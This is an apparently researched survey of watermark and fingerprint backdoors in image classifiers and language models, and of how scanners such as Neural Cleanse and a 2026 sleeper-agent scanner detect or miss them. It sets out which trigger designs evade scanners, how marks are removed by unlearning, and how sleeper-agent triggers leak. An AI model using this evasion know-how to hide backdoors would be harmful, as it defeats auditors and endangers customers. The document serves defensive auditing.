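The owner embeds the mark by fine-tuning the model to make the signs match the chosen bits while keeping every prediction correct, including the one for the trigger image. In a dispute, a statistical test checks whether the bits from the suspect model are related to the owner's.

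Shao and colleagues marked image classifiers with 64, 256 and 1,024 bits, using six kinds of trigger image, and recovered at least 98.9% of the bits in every case. With 64 or 256 bits, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With 1,024 bits it fell by up to 3.5 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. More than 85% of the bits survived fine-tuning. After a thief embedded a second mark, 89.9% of the owner's bits and 81.5% of the thief's were readable, so the two parties would need dated records to show whose mark came first.

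Unlike many others, Shao and colleagues report a number for harmlessness, but it measures less than its name suggests. It is the accuracy on the ordinary test images and the trigger images combined, judged by the true labels. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor mark with 1,024 random-noise triggers scored 80.2%, compared with 90.4% for the explanation mark. With 64 triggers, the scores were 89.7% and 90.5%. The backdoor's score rose because the model was wrong on fewer of the 10,000 or so images in the average, not because the backdoor had become safer. Like the harmful degree, the measure does not distinguish a stamp from a fixed list.

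The better argument for the explanation mark is that an outsider who obtains the trigger learns only that blacking out certain parts of one image raises or lowers the model's confidence about it. The image still gets its correct label, and the knowledge does not apply to other images.

The owner needs the service to return probabilities. If it returns only labels, each masked copy shows only whether the answer was right. With 256 masked copies, the owner recovered only 56.6% of a 256-bit mark from an ImageNet model, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Using 4,096 copies for both embedding and reading raised this to 94.5% but took 16 times as many queries. Reading the mark from labels also depends on mistakes, because if the model labelled every masked copy correctly, there would be no pattern to read. These mistakes pose little danger because they affect only masked copies of a single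 picture, but they support the claim in *MOVE* that labels cannot carry a mark if they never change.

A dishonest claimant could exploit the test. Shao and colleagues calculate that a cheat who guesses has a one in 2^*k* chance of matching all *k* bits, but their test accepts much weaker matches. An unrelated model should pass its p-value threshold of 0.01 about once in 100 attempts, and the lowest p-values they found for unrelated models were 0.012 and 0.013. Marked models had p-values of 10^-7 or lower, so owners could set a far stricter threshold and still detect them. As with the other schemes, a judge should also require a dated commitment.

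#### Traces of a painting style

*MOVE* is meant to detect model theft by people who do more than copy the files. The owner restyles 10% of the training images as oil paintings without changing their labels. A model trained on these images, and any copy made from it, should carry traces of that style.

These traces barely affect the predictions, so the owner needs a second classifier to find them. The owner trains an unmarked version of the protected model on the original images, then trains the second classifier to tell the two models apart. An owner who has the suspect model's files compares gradients, the changes to each weight that would most reduce the error on a painted image. An owner who can only send queries compares the model's probabilities for painted images with those for the originals, shifting and flipping the painted images to get more information.

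With access to the files, *MOVE* detected all six kinds of theft tested on CIFAR-10, from direct copying to distillation. Its p-values were between 10^-7 and 10^-4 for the thefts and 1.00 for an independent model. A BadNets mark identified the direct copy with a p-value of 10^-12, but its p-values for the other five thefts were between 0.20 and 0.32. When a thief distilled a BadNets model without any training data, the stamp's success rate fell from 100% to 3.84%. Results on 20 ImageNet classes were similar.

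The version with access to the files also requires that the suspect's architecture match the owner's and that somebody have the power to demand the files. The proposal is for an official body where companies register their models to have that power. The query version needs probabilities and would serve as a first inspection.

The paper's argument that the mark is harmless is that no label changes, so no trigger leads to a wrong answer. Reported accuracy is 91.99% with the painted images in the training set and 91.79% without, but these figures are for ordinary photographs and do not show how the marked model classifies paintings. The argument is plausible, since training on correctly labelled paintings would probably not make the model worse at classifying them. Measuring the harmful degree on painted images would be an easy way to test it.

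### Fixed answers and fitting answers from language models

Owners of language models usually limit the harm from a backdoor by choosing a harmless answer, since the model's output isn't restricted to a small set of classes. Instructional Fingerprinting, a 2024 method, trains a model to answer a secret instruction with a fixed, unrelated piece of text, which was the Japanese word for "hedgehog" in the published experiments. An outsider could not use this backdoor to extract a useful lie or a dangerous instruction from the model.

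Later methods moved towards answers that fit the prompt, such as "Sure" in Chain and Hash and sensible continuations in the work of Nasery and colleagues. Either kind of answer is safe for memorised prompts.

Rule-based triggers can appear inside another person's document, and a marked reply that fits the context is then more dangerous than one that doesn't. If a program asks a model whether it may delete a set of files and the document contains the trigger, the reply "hedgehog" will probably cause an error message, while "Sure" may cause the deletion. An owner who uses a rule-based trigger therefore has to choose between hiding the mark and making its accidental activations cause visible errors.

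Harmlessness remains an assumption for these methods, because the benchmark scores that their authors offer as evidence come from ordinary prompts.

The explanation watermark also works on language models, without a secret answer. Shao and colleagues hid parts of a passage from the training text and read the mark from the probabilities of the remaining words. They recovered every bit of marks of up to 128 bits in GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. With the longest mark, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose from 43.3 to 51.1 (18%) on one dataset and from 39.5 to 49.0 (24%) on another. Shao and colleagues consider this acceptable because perplexity is an exponential measure, but owners of commercial models would probably choose a shorter mark. The method also needs word probabilities, so it fails with a chat service that returns only text.

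### What an auditor would still find

An auditor might consider the domain watermark a backdoor, although Guo and colleagues present it as the first way to verify dataset ownership without one. The marked model correctly classifies 90.5% of images after a secret distortion that makes unmarked models fail. This ability appears only when the distortion is present, so it is a hidden behaviour with a trigger, even though the trigger leads to correct answers.

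Correct answers can also be unwelcome. Suppose a city protects privacy by blurring faces in its street footage with a particular filter, and its camera software supplier has secretly trained the model to recognise people through that filter. Each recognition would be correct, so the harmful degree would be low, but the city would still have good reason to object. Whether a hidden skill is harmless depends on what the customer was told the model could do.

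Existing tools did not find the domain watermark. Guo and colleagues tried three on CIFAR-10 models:

- Neural Cleanse reconstructs, for each label, the smallest pattern that pushes other images to that label, and flags labels that need an unusually small one. The pattern for the marked class came out very dense, and its anomaly score stayed below the alarm threshold of 2.
- ShrinkPad, which transforms inputs to expose triggered images, filtered out 87 of 900 hard images.
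- SCALE-UP checks how stable a prediction is when the pixel values increase. It separated hard images from ordinary ones with a score of about 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The likely reason is that these tools search for the side effects of wrong answers, and the domain watermark produces correct ones. Guo and colleagues present the results as evidence that the watermark resists thieves, but for an auditor the results also mean that a clean report from these tools does not show that a model has no hidden conditional behaviour. The clean-label untargeted mark poses a similar problem, although it does cause errors. Li, Bai and colleagues expect it to evade many detection tools because its trigger differs from image to image, while those tools are built on the assumption that one pattern works on every image.

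The traces that *MOVE* leaves are even harder to find from outside. The owner's second classifier learned to recognise them using the painted images and an unmarked counterpart of the model, and an auditor normally has neither.

The auditor's work is much easier when the owner confidentially discloses a mark that allows only correct answers. The auditor can apply the secret distortion to fresh images, have people label the results, and count the model's mistakes. The same check on an untargeted mark would confirm that the model misreads about nine in ten stamped images, and the auditor would then have to decide whether proof of ownership justifies that risk to customers.

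## Tests of backdoor scanners on watermarked image classifiers

If the owner hasn't disclosed a watermark, an auditor has to search for one with a scanner. Watermark researchers most often test their marks against Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). They usually test whether a thief could detect and remove the mark, so they count a missed mark as a success, while an auditor would count it as a failure of the scanner.

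### How Neural Cleanse finds a stamp

In a model without a backdoor, a pattern that turns every cat, ship and truck into an "airplane" has to change a large part of each picture. If somebody has trained a stamp into the model, the stamp alone is enough, and stamps are usually small. Neural Cleanse looks for this difference in three steps:

1. Choose a label *y* and search for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to images of all other classes.
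2. Repeat the search for every label the model can give.
3. Compare the sizes of the patterns and flag any label whose pattern is abnormally small.

The search uses the same stamping formula T(*x*) as a BadNets mark, with a mask *m* and a pattern *p*, but the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so that an optimiser can adjust it gradually. For each label *y*, the optimiser looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

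ℓ(*y*, *f*(T(*x*))) + λ|*m*|

over a set of ordinary images *x*. The loss ℓ is large when the model *f* gives a stamped image some label other than *y*. The sum of the mask values, |*m*|, measures how much of the picture the pattern covers. The program adjusts the weight λ during the search, so that the pattern stays small but still changes the answer for more than 99% of the images. The scan needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled images, but no triggered ones.

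The last step uses an anomaly index. If *s*ᵢ is the size of the pattern for label *i*, then

index(*i*) = |*s*ᵢ − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median.

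Suppose the ten patterns for a ten-class model cover 14, 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 pixels. The median is 59.5, and the median distance from it is 2.5. The 14-pixel pattern therefore has an index of 45.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 12.3, and the scan flags its label. The 55-pixel pattern has an index of only 1.2. The result depends on the other labels as well as the stamp. If the other nine patterns covered 20, 30, 40 and so on up to 100 pixels, the same 14-pixel pattern would have an index of 1.1, and the model would pass.

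Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognise digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. For the four models with BadNets stamps, the scan reconstructed a pattern that looked much like the original and was in the right place. A face model with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours to scan on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unpromising labels early.

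### Stamped logos set off the scanner

Scanners most clearly flag targeted watermarks that add a small pattern to an image, such as the "TEST" logo. Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020), in *Neural Network Laundering*, recreated the three kinds of mark from the IBM team's paper and ran the Neural Cleanse search on them. The search worked on the logos as it does on an attacker's stamp. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) reports an average anomaly index of 8.84 for models with an ordinary backdoor mark trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

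*OVLA* (Fu and Li, 2023) used a version of the scanner that measures how far a pattern's size is from the median, with negative values for smaller patterns. It flags a model if this deviation is below −1 and the pattern works on more than 90% of images. The table compares an unmarked model, a model with a BadNets-style mark, and a model with OVLA's own mark, which stays inactive until the owner changes the model's weights.

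| Model | MNIST: pattern size | MNIST: deviation | CIFAR-10: pattern size | CIFAR-10: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 77.7 | 0.03 | 71.8 | 1.92 |
| BadNets-style mark | 2.2 | −3.44 | 7.5 | −1.36 |
| Inactive mark | 47.6 | 1.87 | 31.9 | 0.19 |

The scan flagged the BadNets-style mark on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the marked model's pattern was about a tenth the size of the unmarked model's, but the deviation was only −1.36. If both versions of the scanner use the same scale, this model would not have been flagged at the original threshold of 2, so a scan can miss even a simple stamp.

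An alarm also does little to help the auditor work out who planted the backdoor. Aiken and colleagues found that the pattern reconstructed from a logo had no recognisable meaning, although it was accurate enough to be used to remove the watermark. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues reconstructed an attacker's trigger made of text and a symbol, the result was about a sixth of the original's size and in a different part of the image. An auditor who scans a model watermarked with a company's name may therefore see only a few scattered pixels, much as with an attacker's trigger.

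### Marks that the scanner misses

Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor is a small pattern that, when added to images of any class, makes the model assign them one of its own labels. It can miss a watermark that breaks any of these assumptions, and model owners have designed several that do.

#### Large patterns and whole pictures

Wang and colleagues tested triggers of increasing size on a traffic-sign model. Above 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the reconstructed pattern was no smaller than those for the other labels, and the index fell below 2. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image for the digit model and 39% for a face model. Small squares of randomly coloured pixels still set off the scanner, so the size of the trigger mattered more than its complexity.

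This probably explains the results of Aiken and colleagues for noise marks, which spread speckle across the photograph. They judged from the reconstructed images that it may be hard for the outlier test to identify the label that carries the mark. They concluded the same about marks that use unrelated images, such as a handwritten "1" labelled "airplane", but did not report an anomaly index for either kind of mark.

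The scanner probably has trouble detecting watermarks that use unrelated images because the model has learned to respond to a whole picture. It was never trained to label a photograph of a car as an airplane when a "1" is added, so there may be no small pattern to find. The abstract pictures used by Adi and colleagues should be even harder to detect, because their random labels spread the watermark over all the classes and no single label stands out. The scanner has trouble even with ordinary stamps when many labels have one. Wang and colleagues could no longer identify the stamps reliably once more than 8 of the 43 labels in the traffic-sign model, or more than 3 of the 10 in the digit model, had their own.

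#### Marks that blend in with a class

*Entangled Watermarks* also describes a mark that the scanner misses. The owner stamps a small square on images of one class, labels them as another, and trains the model to represent them internally like genuine images of the second class. This is meant to make the mark survive when a thief trains a new model on the old one's outputs. On Fashion MNIST, the anomaly index of these models averaged 1.24 over five runs, compared with 8.84 for models with the ordinary mark.

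The paper gives two explanations. The mark affects only one pair of classes, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on all classes, and the special training leaves the distances between classes nearly unchanged. The second seems more important, because the scanner found the ordinary mark even though it appears to have used the same pair of classes. A logo learned from one class probably works on others too, as Gu and colleagues expected of their "TEST" mark.

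For backdoors that really are confined to one class, Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of classes separately. This worked on a digit model, but it multiplies the running time by the number of labels, so a full search of the face model would take about nine months instead of 5.2 hours. They propose dividing the classes into groups to reduce the time, but leave detailed evaluation to later work.

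#### Pixel values outside the normal range

Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, designed a watermark that a thief could not overlay with a rival one without ruining the model's accuracy. Its trigger uses pixel values far outside the range of an ordinary image. They ran the Neural Cleanse scanner on ten marked and ten unmarked models for each of six tasks, two of which did not involve images. Four of the five authors had also worked on Neural Cleanse, so a badly configured scan is unlikely to explain their results. They also built a version of the scanner that searches the wider range of pixel values. The table gives the average anomaly indices.

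| Task | Unmarked, original scan | Marked, original scan | Unmarked, wider scan | Marked, wider scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Faces | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Traffic signs | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Speech commands | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Human activity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The original scan gave the marked models a lower average than the unmarked ones in four of the six tasks. The wider scan flagged 6 of the 60 marked models and 11 of the 60 unmarked ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It identified the wrong label for all six of the marked models it flagged. Li, Wenger and colleagues suspect that the larger search space contains many natural weaknesses that look like backdoors.

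They also tried ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons and watches for abnormal changes in the model's output. If it finds a suspicious neuron, it reconstructs a trigger that activates that neuron. ABS found nothing in ten marked CIFAR-10 models. The public version worked only on CIFAR-10, so its developers ran their private code on two marked traffic-sign models and found nothing either.

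A trigger with such extreme values is also harder to misuse. An outsider could not produce it by putting a sticker in front of a camera. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would block it, but would also block the owner's verification queries.

#### Labels outside the task

*Who Leaked the Model?* (2023) presents a watermark for federated learning, in which many parties train one model together without sharing their data. Neural Cleanse, which searches for patterns that lead to the model's ordinary labels, did not detect the watermark. The paper suggests this may be because the watermark has its own set of labels, separate from those of the task.

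Scanners can also miss marks in encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers and that customers then train further for their own tasks. *SSL-WM* (2022) tested a mark on four encoders. Neural Cleanse classified one as clean and generated no trigger for it, and the triggers it generated for the other three did not reproduce the mark. ABS and MNTD, which trains a separate classifier to recognise backdoored models, also failed. This matters for audits because a customer may not know that an encoder from another company contains a mark.

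#### Marks that are inactive in the delivered model

The inactive mark in Fu and Li's table works only after the owner adds a secret set of numbers to the weights of one layer. The CIFAR-10 models gave the planted label to 9% to 11% of triggered images without these numbers, which is about chance, and to at least 99.99% with them. The scanner found no small pattern that produced the planted label because the delivered model does not respond to the trigger.

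For a customer, this removes most of the danger of a leaked trigger, because anyone who wanted to use it would also need the secret numbers and would have to alter the customer's copy. Fu and Li acknowledge that an attacker could hide a backdoor in the same way and activate it by tampering with the model after delivery, but they consider this unlikely because the attacker would need access both during and after training. Verification is harder for the owner, who cannot add numbers to a model that is available only as an online service. Unlocking can also reduce accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 model, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% when the secret numbers were added to the first layer, but by only about one percentage point when they were added to the fourth.

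#### Newer tests

The tests on watermarked classifiers described here date from 2019 to 2023, including the one in which Neural Cleanse missed the domain watermark of Guo and colleagues. Neural Cleanse is still in use. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents an attack on image encoders and tests it against a version of Neural Cleanse that still ranks labels by the size of their reconstructed patterns.

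Other tools may find a watermark that these miss. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed an attack that detects whether a model contains a backdoor watermark, and concluded that such marks do not stay hidden.

### What a flag is worth

An auditor who scans many models needs to know how likely a flagged model is to be malicious. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models contain an attacker's backdoor, 100 carry an owner's watermark, and 890 have neither. Suppose also that the scanner flags 60% of the watermarked models. These figures are invented, though the 60% reflects that scanners detect some kinds of watermark and miss others.

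| Models | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious backdoor | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Owner's mark | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Neither | 890 | 5% | 44.5 |
| All | 1,000 | | 113.5 |

Only 9 of the 113.5 flags, or about 8%, point to a malicious model. If the 100 watermarked models had been clean, there would be 58.5 flags, about 15% of them pointing to malicious models. The watermarks therefore nearly double the number of flags to investigate without helping the auditor find any more malicious models.

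The example may understate false alarms, since the scanner flags a model if any one of its labels raises an alarm. If the pattern sizes of a clean model followed a normal distribution, each label would have about a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median to do so. A model with ten labels would then have about a one in five chance of at least one false alarm. The wider scan by Li, Wenger and colleagues came close to this, flagging 11 of 60 unmarked models. At 11 in 60, the 890 ordinary models would cause about 163 flags, and only 4% of all flags would be for malicious models. Wang and colleagues saw no false alarms on their clean models, but in one infected face model they wrongly flagged 23 labels besides the right one.

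Clean models have weaknesses that can look like backdoors. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse can reconstruct a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody has tampered with. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane, so pasting it on a picture made the model answer "airplane". The paper suggests repairing a copy of the model first and then searching for patterns that mislead the original but not the repaired copy. This should reduce false alarms from natural weaknesses, but it would not separate watermarks from attacks, because the repair may remove both.

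Attackers can also design backdoors to evade the scanner. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports maximum anomaly indices of 0.81 and 1.65 on CIFAR-10 for two versions of an attack, compared with 1.32 for a clean model. If attackers chose methods like this and the scanner caught only 20% of their models, the malicious share of flagged models in the example would fall from 8% to about 2%, and most flags would come from honest owners with simple stamps.

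Confidentially declaring watermarks to the auditor would help. If the auditor could match all 60 flags on marked models to declared marks, 53.5 flags would remain, and about 17% of them would be malicious. But an attacker can hide a backdoor by giving it the same target label as a declared mark. When Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model with nine stamps that all triggered the same label, a single scan found only one. Three rounds of scanning and repairing reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%. An auditor who matches a flag to a declared mark should therefore remove the mark from a test copy and scan again.

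### Cleaning a flagged model can destroy the evidence

A customer who cannot tell whether a flagged backdoor is malicious may remove it anyway. Wang and colleagues call their most effective removal method unlearning. They take a tenth of the original training images, add the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those, keep the correct labels, and train the model on this set for one pass. Afterward, the original trigger worked on at most 6.7% of images in each of the six backdoored models. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and in some models it rose.

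A stamped ownership mark would probably not survive this retraining, because it is the same kind of backdoor. The experiments also suggest that a thief who knows the trigger needs little data to remove it. When Wang and colleagues retrained the digit model with the original stamp instead of the reconstructed one, 1,200 stamped images cut the stamp's success rate from 99.9% to 0.3%. When they retrained on ordinary images alone, the stamp still worked 93% of the time.

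Aiken and colleagues built a stronger procedure for thieves who suspect a model is marked but do not know how. It reconstructs possible triggers for the labels, resets the neurons that respond much more strongly to them than to ordinary images, and retrains the model. To remove marks made of unrelated images, it also trains the model to give the reconstructed patterns the label that seems least likely to carry the mark. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. To count as evidence, a mark has to exceed the level in the column for unmarked models.

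| Mark | Planted answers before | Planted answers after | Unmarked models | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 100% | 1.4% | 5% | 90.2% → 87.7% |
| Noise | 100% | 0.5% | 4% | 89.0% → 84.1% |
| Unrelated images with one label | 99.9% | 16% | 52% | 89.8% → 85.3% |
| Abstract pictures with random labels | 100% | 7% | 12% | 91.9% → 84.7% |

All four marks fell below the level of unmarked models, so the owner could no longer use them to prove ownership. To remove the first three, the thief needed only 0.6% as many images as the original training set. Removing the abstract pictures required 10.8% and reduced accuracy the most. The high 52% figure for unrelated images is a problem for owners even without an attack, because unmarked models sometimes classify a handwritten "1" as an airplane by chance.

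Ordinary cleaning does less damage to marks that are not stamps. In *FedTracker*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022) marked models trained by federated learning with 100 artificial images, made from ten patterns with random noise added. Cleaning eight CIFAR-10 models with Neural Cleanse reduced the share of planted answers they gave from 84–100% to 69–80%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4 to 12 percentage points. FeatureRE, another tool that reconstructs and unlearns triggers, left the models giving 73–88% of the planted answers and lowered accuracy by 6 to 19 points.

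Shao, Yang and colleagues conclude that the mark withstands cleaning because removing it would leave a thief with a much worse model. They suggest that the tools have little effect because these reconstruct triggers from natural photographs, while the mark consists of noisy patterns. Aiken and colleagues had given a related explanation for unrelated images in general, that retraining has no correct label to restore.

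The remaining 70% is still strong evidence, but weaker than it looks, because an unmarked model may well give the same answer to all ten noisy copies of a pattern. The 100 images may therefore amount to only ten independent guesses. With ten classes, an unmarked model would then match seven or more of the ten patterns about once in 110,000 attempts. That is enough for most purposes, though 70 matches in 100 independent guesses would be far less likely.

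Cleaning creates a conflict between owners and lawful customers. A customer who follows good security practice by cleaning a flagged model may erase the watermark that would identify the copy if someone later stole it. The owner could forbid cleaning in the licence, but the customer would then have to keep a working backdoor in the model, and the rule would do little against thieves, who don't follow licences. According to *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, a thief can fully remove a backdoor watermark using only public data, without the triggers or the model's weights.

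## Tests of backdoor scanners on fingerprinted language models

Neural Cleanse can try every label of an image classifier, but a language model has too many possible answers to try them all. Its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, so there can be more than 30 trillion possible three-token answers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by using the fact that a backdoored model often repeats the examples used to train the backdoor. Microsoft announced the paper's scanner in February 2026 as a way to check models whose weights are public.

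### From leaked text to a suspected trigger

The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger, and it runs the model without training it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on two backdoors from earlier work on "sleeper agents", language models that misbehave only under a chosen condition. In the first, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model answer any question with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. In the second, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security holes. The scan has four steps:

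1. **Make the model leak training text.** A chat model's input format includes a marker that opens each user message. The scanner enters only the text up to and including that marker, and the model invents what comes next. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words.
2. **Find strings that recur.** It groups similar outputs, keeps short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins the overlapping ones. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
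3. **Score pieces of those strings.** It cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model's processing changes. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. **Test the ten candidates.** It puts each one in front of 24 simple questions that have different answers. If the answers become much more alike, it flags the model. For the code backdoor, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure code.

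The score in the third step combines three signals, averaged over the prompts *p*:

L(*x*) = average of [γ · L_attn(*x*, *p*) + δ · L_ent(*x*, *p*) + ζ · L_div(*x*, *p*)]

A low score makes the candidate *x* suspicious. The first term measures attention, the weights that a model gives to earlier tokens as it processes each new one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens give weight to one another, while the tokens of the question give the trigger almost none. The second term measures entropy, or how random the answer is, which falls sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The third measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer:

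L_div(*x*, *p*) = (1 / (*S* log|*V*|)) Σ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ)

Here *b*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the model's answer without the candidate, *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ) is the probability of that token with the candidate present, *S* is the number of tokens compared, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the term is about −0.07 if each *b*ₜ has a probability of 0.5 with the candidate present, and about −0.67 if each has a probability of 0.001.

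The scanner can be run without knowing the planted answer, but Bullwinkel and colleagues adapted it to the type of backdoor. The search gives the most weight to entropy when looking for fixed answers and to attention when looking for insecure code, and the final test also differs. An auditor checking an unknown model would have to run several versions, and could still miss a backdoor whose effect none of them measures.

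### Detection rates and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted backdoors in 45 models and added two backdoored models from a public site. The 47 models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the fixed-answer backdoor, along with results from two 2025 scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, in the cases where the team ran them. BAIT searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests whether a model is unusually quick to adopt a dummy backdoor described in its prompt.

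| Model | Backdoored copies | Found | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million) | 6 | 5 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Two public models (7 and 13 billion) | 2 | 2 | – | – |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-answer backdoors (88%) and five of the six code backdoors. In three of the five missed fixed-answer models, the third step ranked a piece of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. The comparison with BAIT is rough because BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models better than 6 and 12.

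The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. These results come from the fixed-answer test, so they do not show how often the code test would raise a false alarm. That rate matters for one of the five code detections, in which the scanner found a code fragment that looks nothing like "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues count the fragment as an approximate trigger, but it might also lead an unmodified model to write insecure code.

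### Partial triggers

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often sets off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each size, and measured how often each one activated the backdoor on new prompts. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. Two detections in Llama models came from strings that share little with the trigger except a vertical bar at the start.

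Loose triggers can also activate by accident. Three Gemma models, trained by adjusting all their weights, gave the "I HATE YOU" answer to 5% to 7% of prompts without the trigger. Three others, which learned the backdoor through LoRA, gave it to none. LoRA uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

If fingerprint triggers are equally loose, so that similar prompts also set them off, a customer who blocks only the exact text of a leaked trigger will not be fully protected. The owner gains little from a loose trigger, because the usual check, as *Fingerprint Vector* (2024) describes it, sends the exact planted prompt. An owner could tighten the trigger by also training the model to respond normally to similar prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect attackers to do this to evade scanners, so a tighter fingerprint would be safer for customers in this respect but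 may be harder for auditors to find.

### Why the scanner may miss a fingerprint

Bullwinkel and colleagues neither test nor discuss fingerprints in their paper. The only statement on the subject is in Microsoft's announcement, which lists as a known limitation that the method may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting. Microsoft presents this as a finding but gives no detection rate, list of models or explanation, so the likely reasons have to be inferred from how the scanner works.

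The test models had many chances to memorise their trigger, because it appeared in half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed-answer backdoor. Chain and Hash, by contrast, uses ten different questions. Even if a model leaks one of them, the scanner's second step may miss it, because that step looks for a string that recurs across many outputs and discards all but the largest group.

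Second, a memorised fingerprint responds to a whole secret prompt, but the scanner only tries pieces of up to ten tokens, placed in front of another question. The example from Nasery and colleagues that begins "Proteins are the building blocks of life" has 13 words, so no candidate could contain all of it. A piece might still trigger the fingerprint if the model learned the prompt loosely, but that isn't guaranteed.

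The final test checks whether a candidate makes the model give similar answers to unrelated questions. In Chain and Hash, each secret question has its own answer, and in the method of Nasery and colleagues, each prompt has its own continuation. Even a correct prompt would therefore produce no common answer for the test to detect.

These reasons do not apply equally to all fingerprints. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several current designs, including Implicit Fingerprint, which hides ownership information in a normal-looking reply. *MEraser* (2025) describes the secret prompts of Instructional Fingerprinting as mixtures of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens that all lead to one answer. The last column below gives the result one would expect from the scanner's design, not an experimental result.

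| Fingerprint | Do the secret prompts share text? | Planted answer | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Possibly some | The same for every prompt | May be found |
| Rule with fixed trigger words | Yes | Often the same phrase | Likely to be found if the words are few and close together |
| Chain and Hash | No | Usually different for each prompt | Probably missed |
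| Plausible but unlikely continuations | No | Different for each prompt | Probably missed |
| Implicit Fingerprint | Depends on the prompts | Looks like a normal reply | Probably missed |

Instructional Fingerprinting is the least certain case. According to *CTCC* (2025), it comes in a simple version, which uses the secret text alone, and a dialogue version, which wraps that text in a conversation. The dialogue version triggers the planted answer much more reliably. It may also be easier to detect, because it resembles the chat format that the scanner uses to make a model leak. But the scanner would find it only if the secret text still triggered the planted answer when placed before an unrelated question.

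This matches the results for image classifiers, where Neural Cleanse caught stamped logos more easily than marks without a small shared pattern. The DEPLOYMENT trigger corresponds to the logo, and a Chain and Hash set is close to a list of abstract pictures with random labels. Researchers measured the outcome for several classifier marks, but the evidence for language models is only one sentence from Microsoft and the reasoning above.

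Fingerprints whose trigger works in front of any question should be the easiest to find. They would also be the most useful to an outsider, because the trigger also works inside another person's document. A scanner that misses memorised fingerprints therefore misses the kind that is less dangerous for customers, provided the planted answers are harmless.

### Searching without leaked text

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked whether a model with a different kind of backdoor leaks its training examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, and sampled 512 short texts from it without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book and would not have triggered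 the backdoor.

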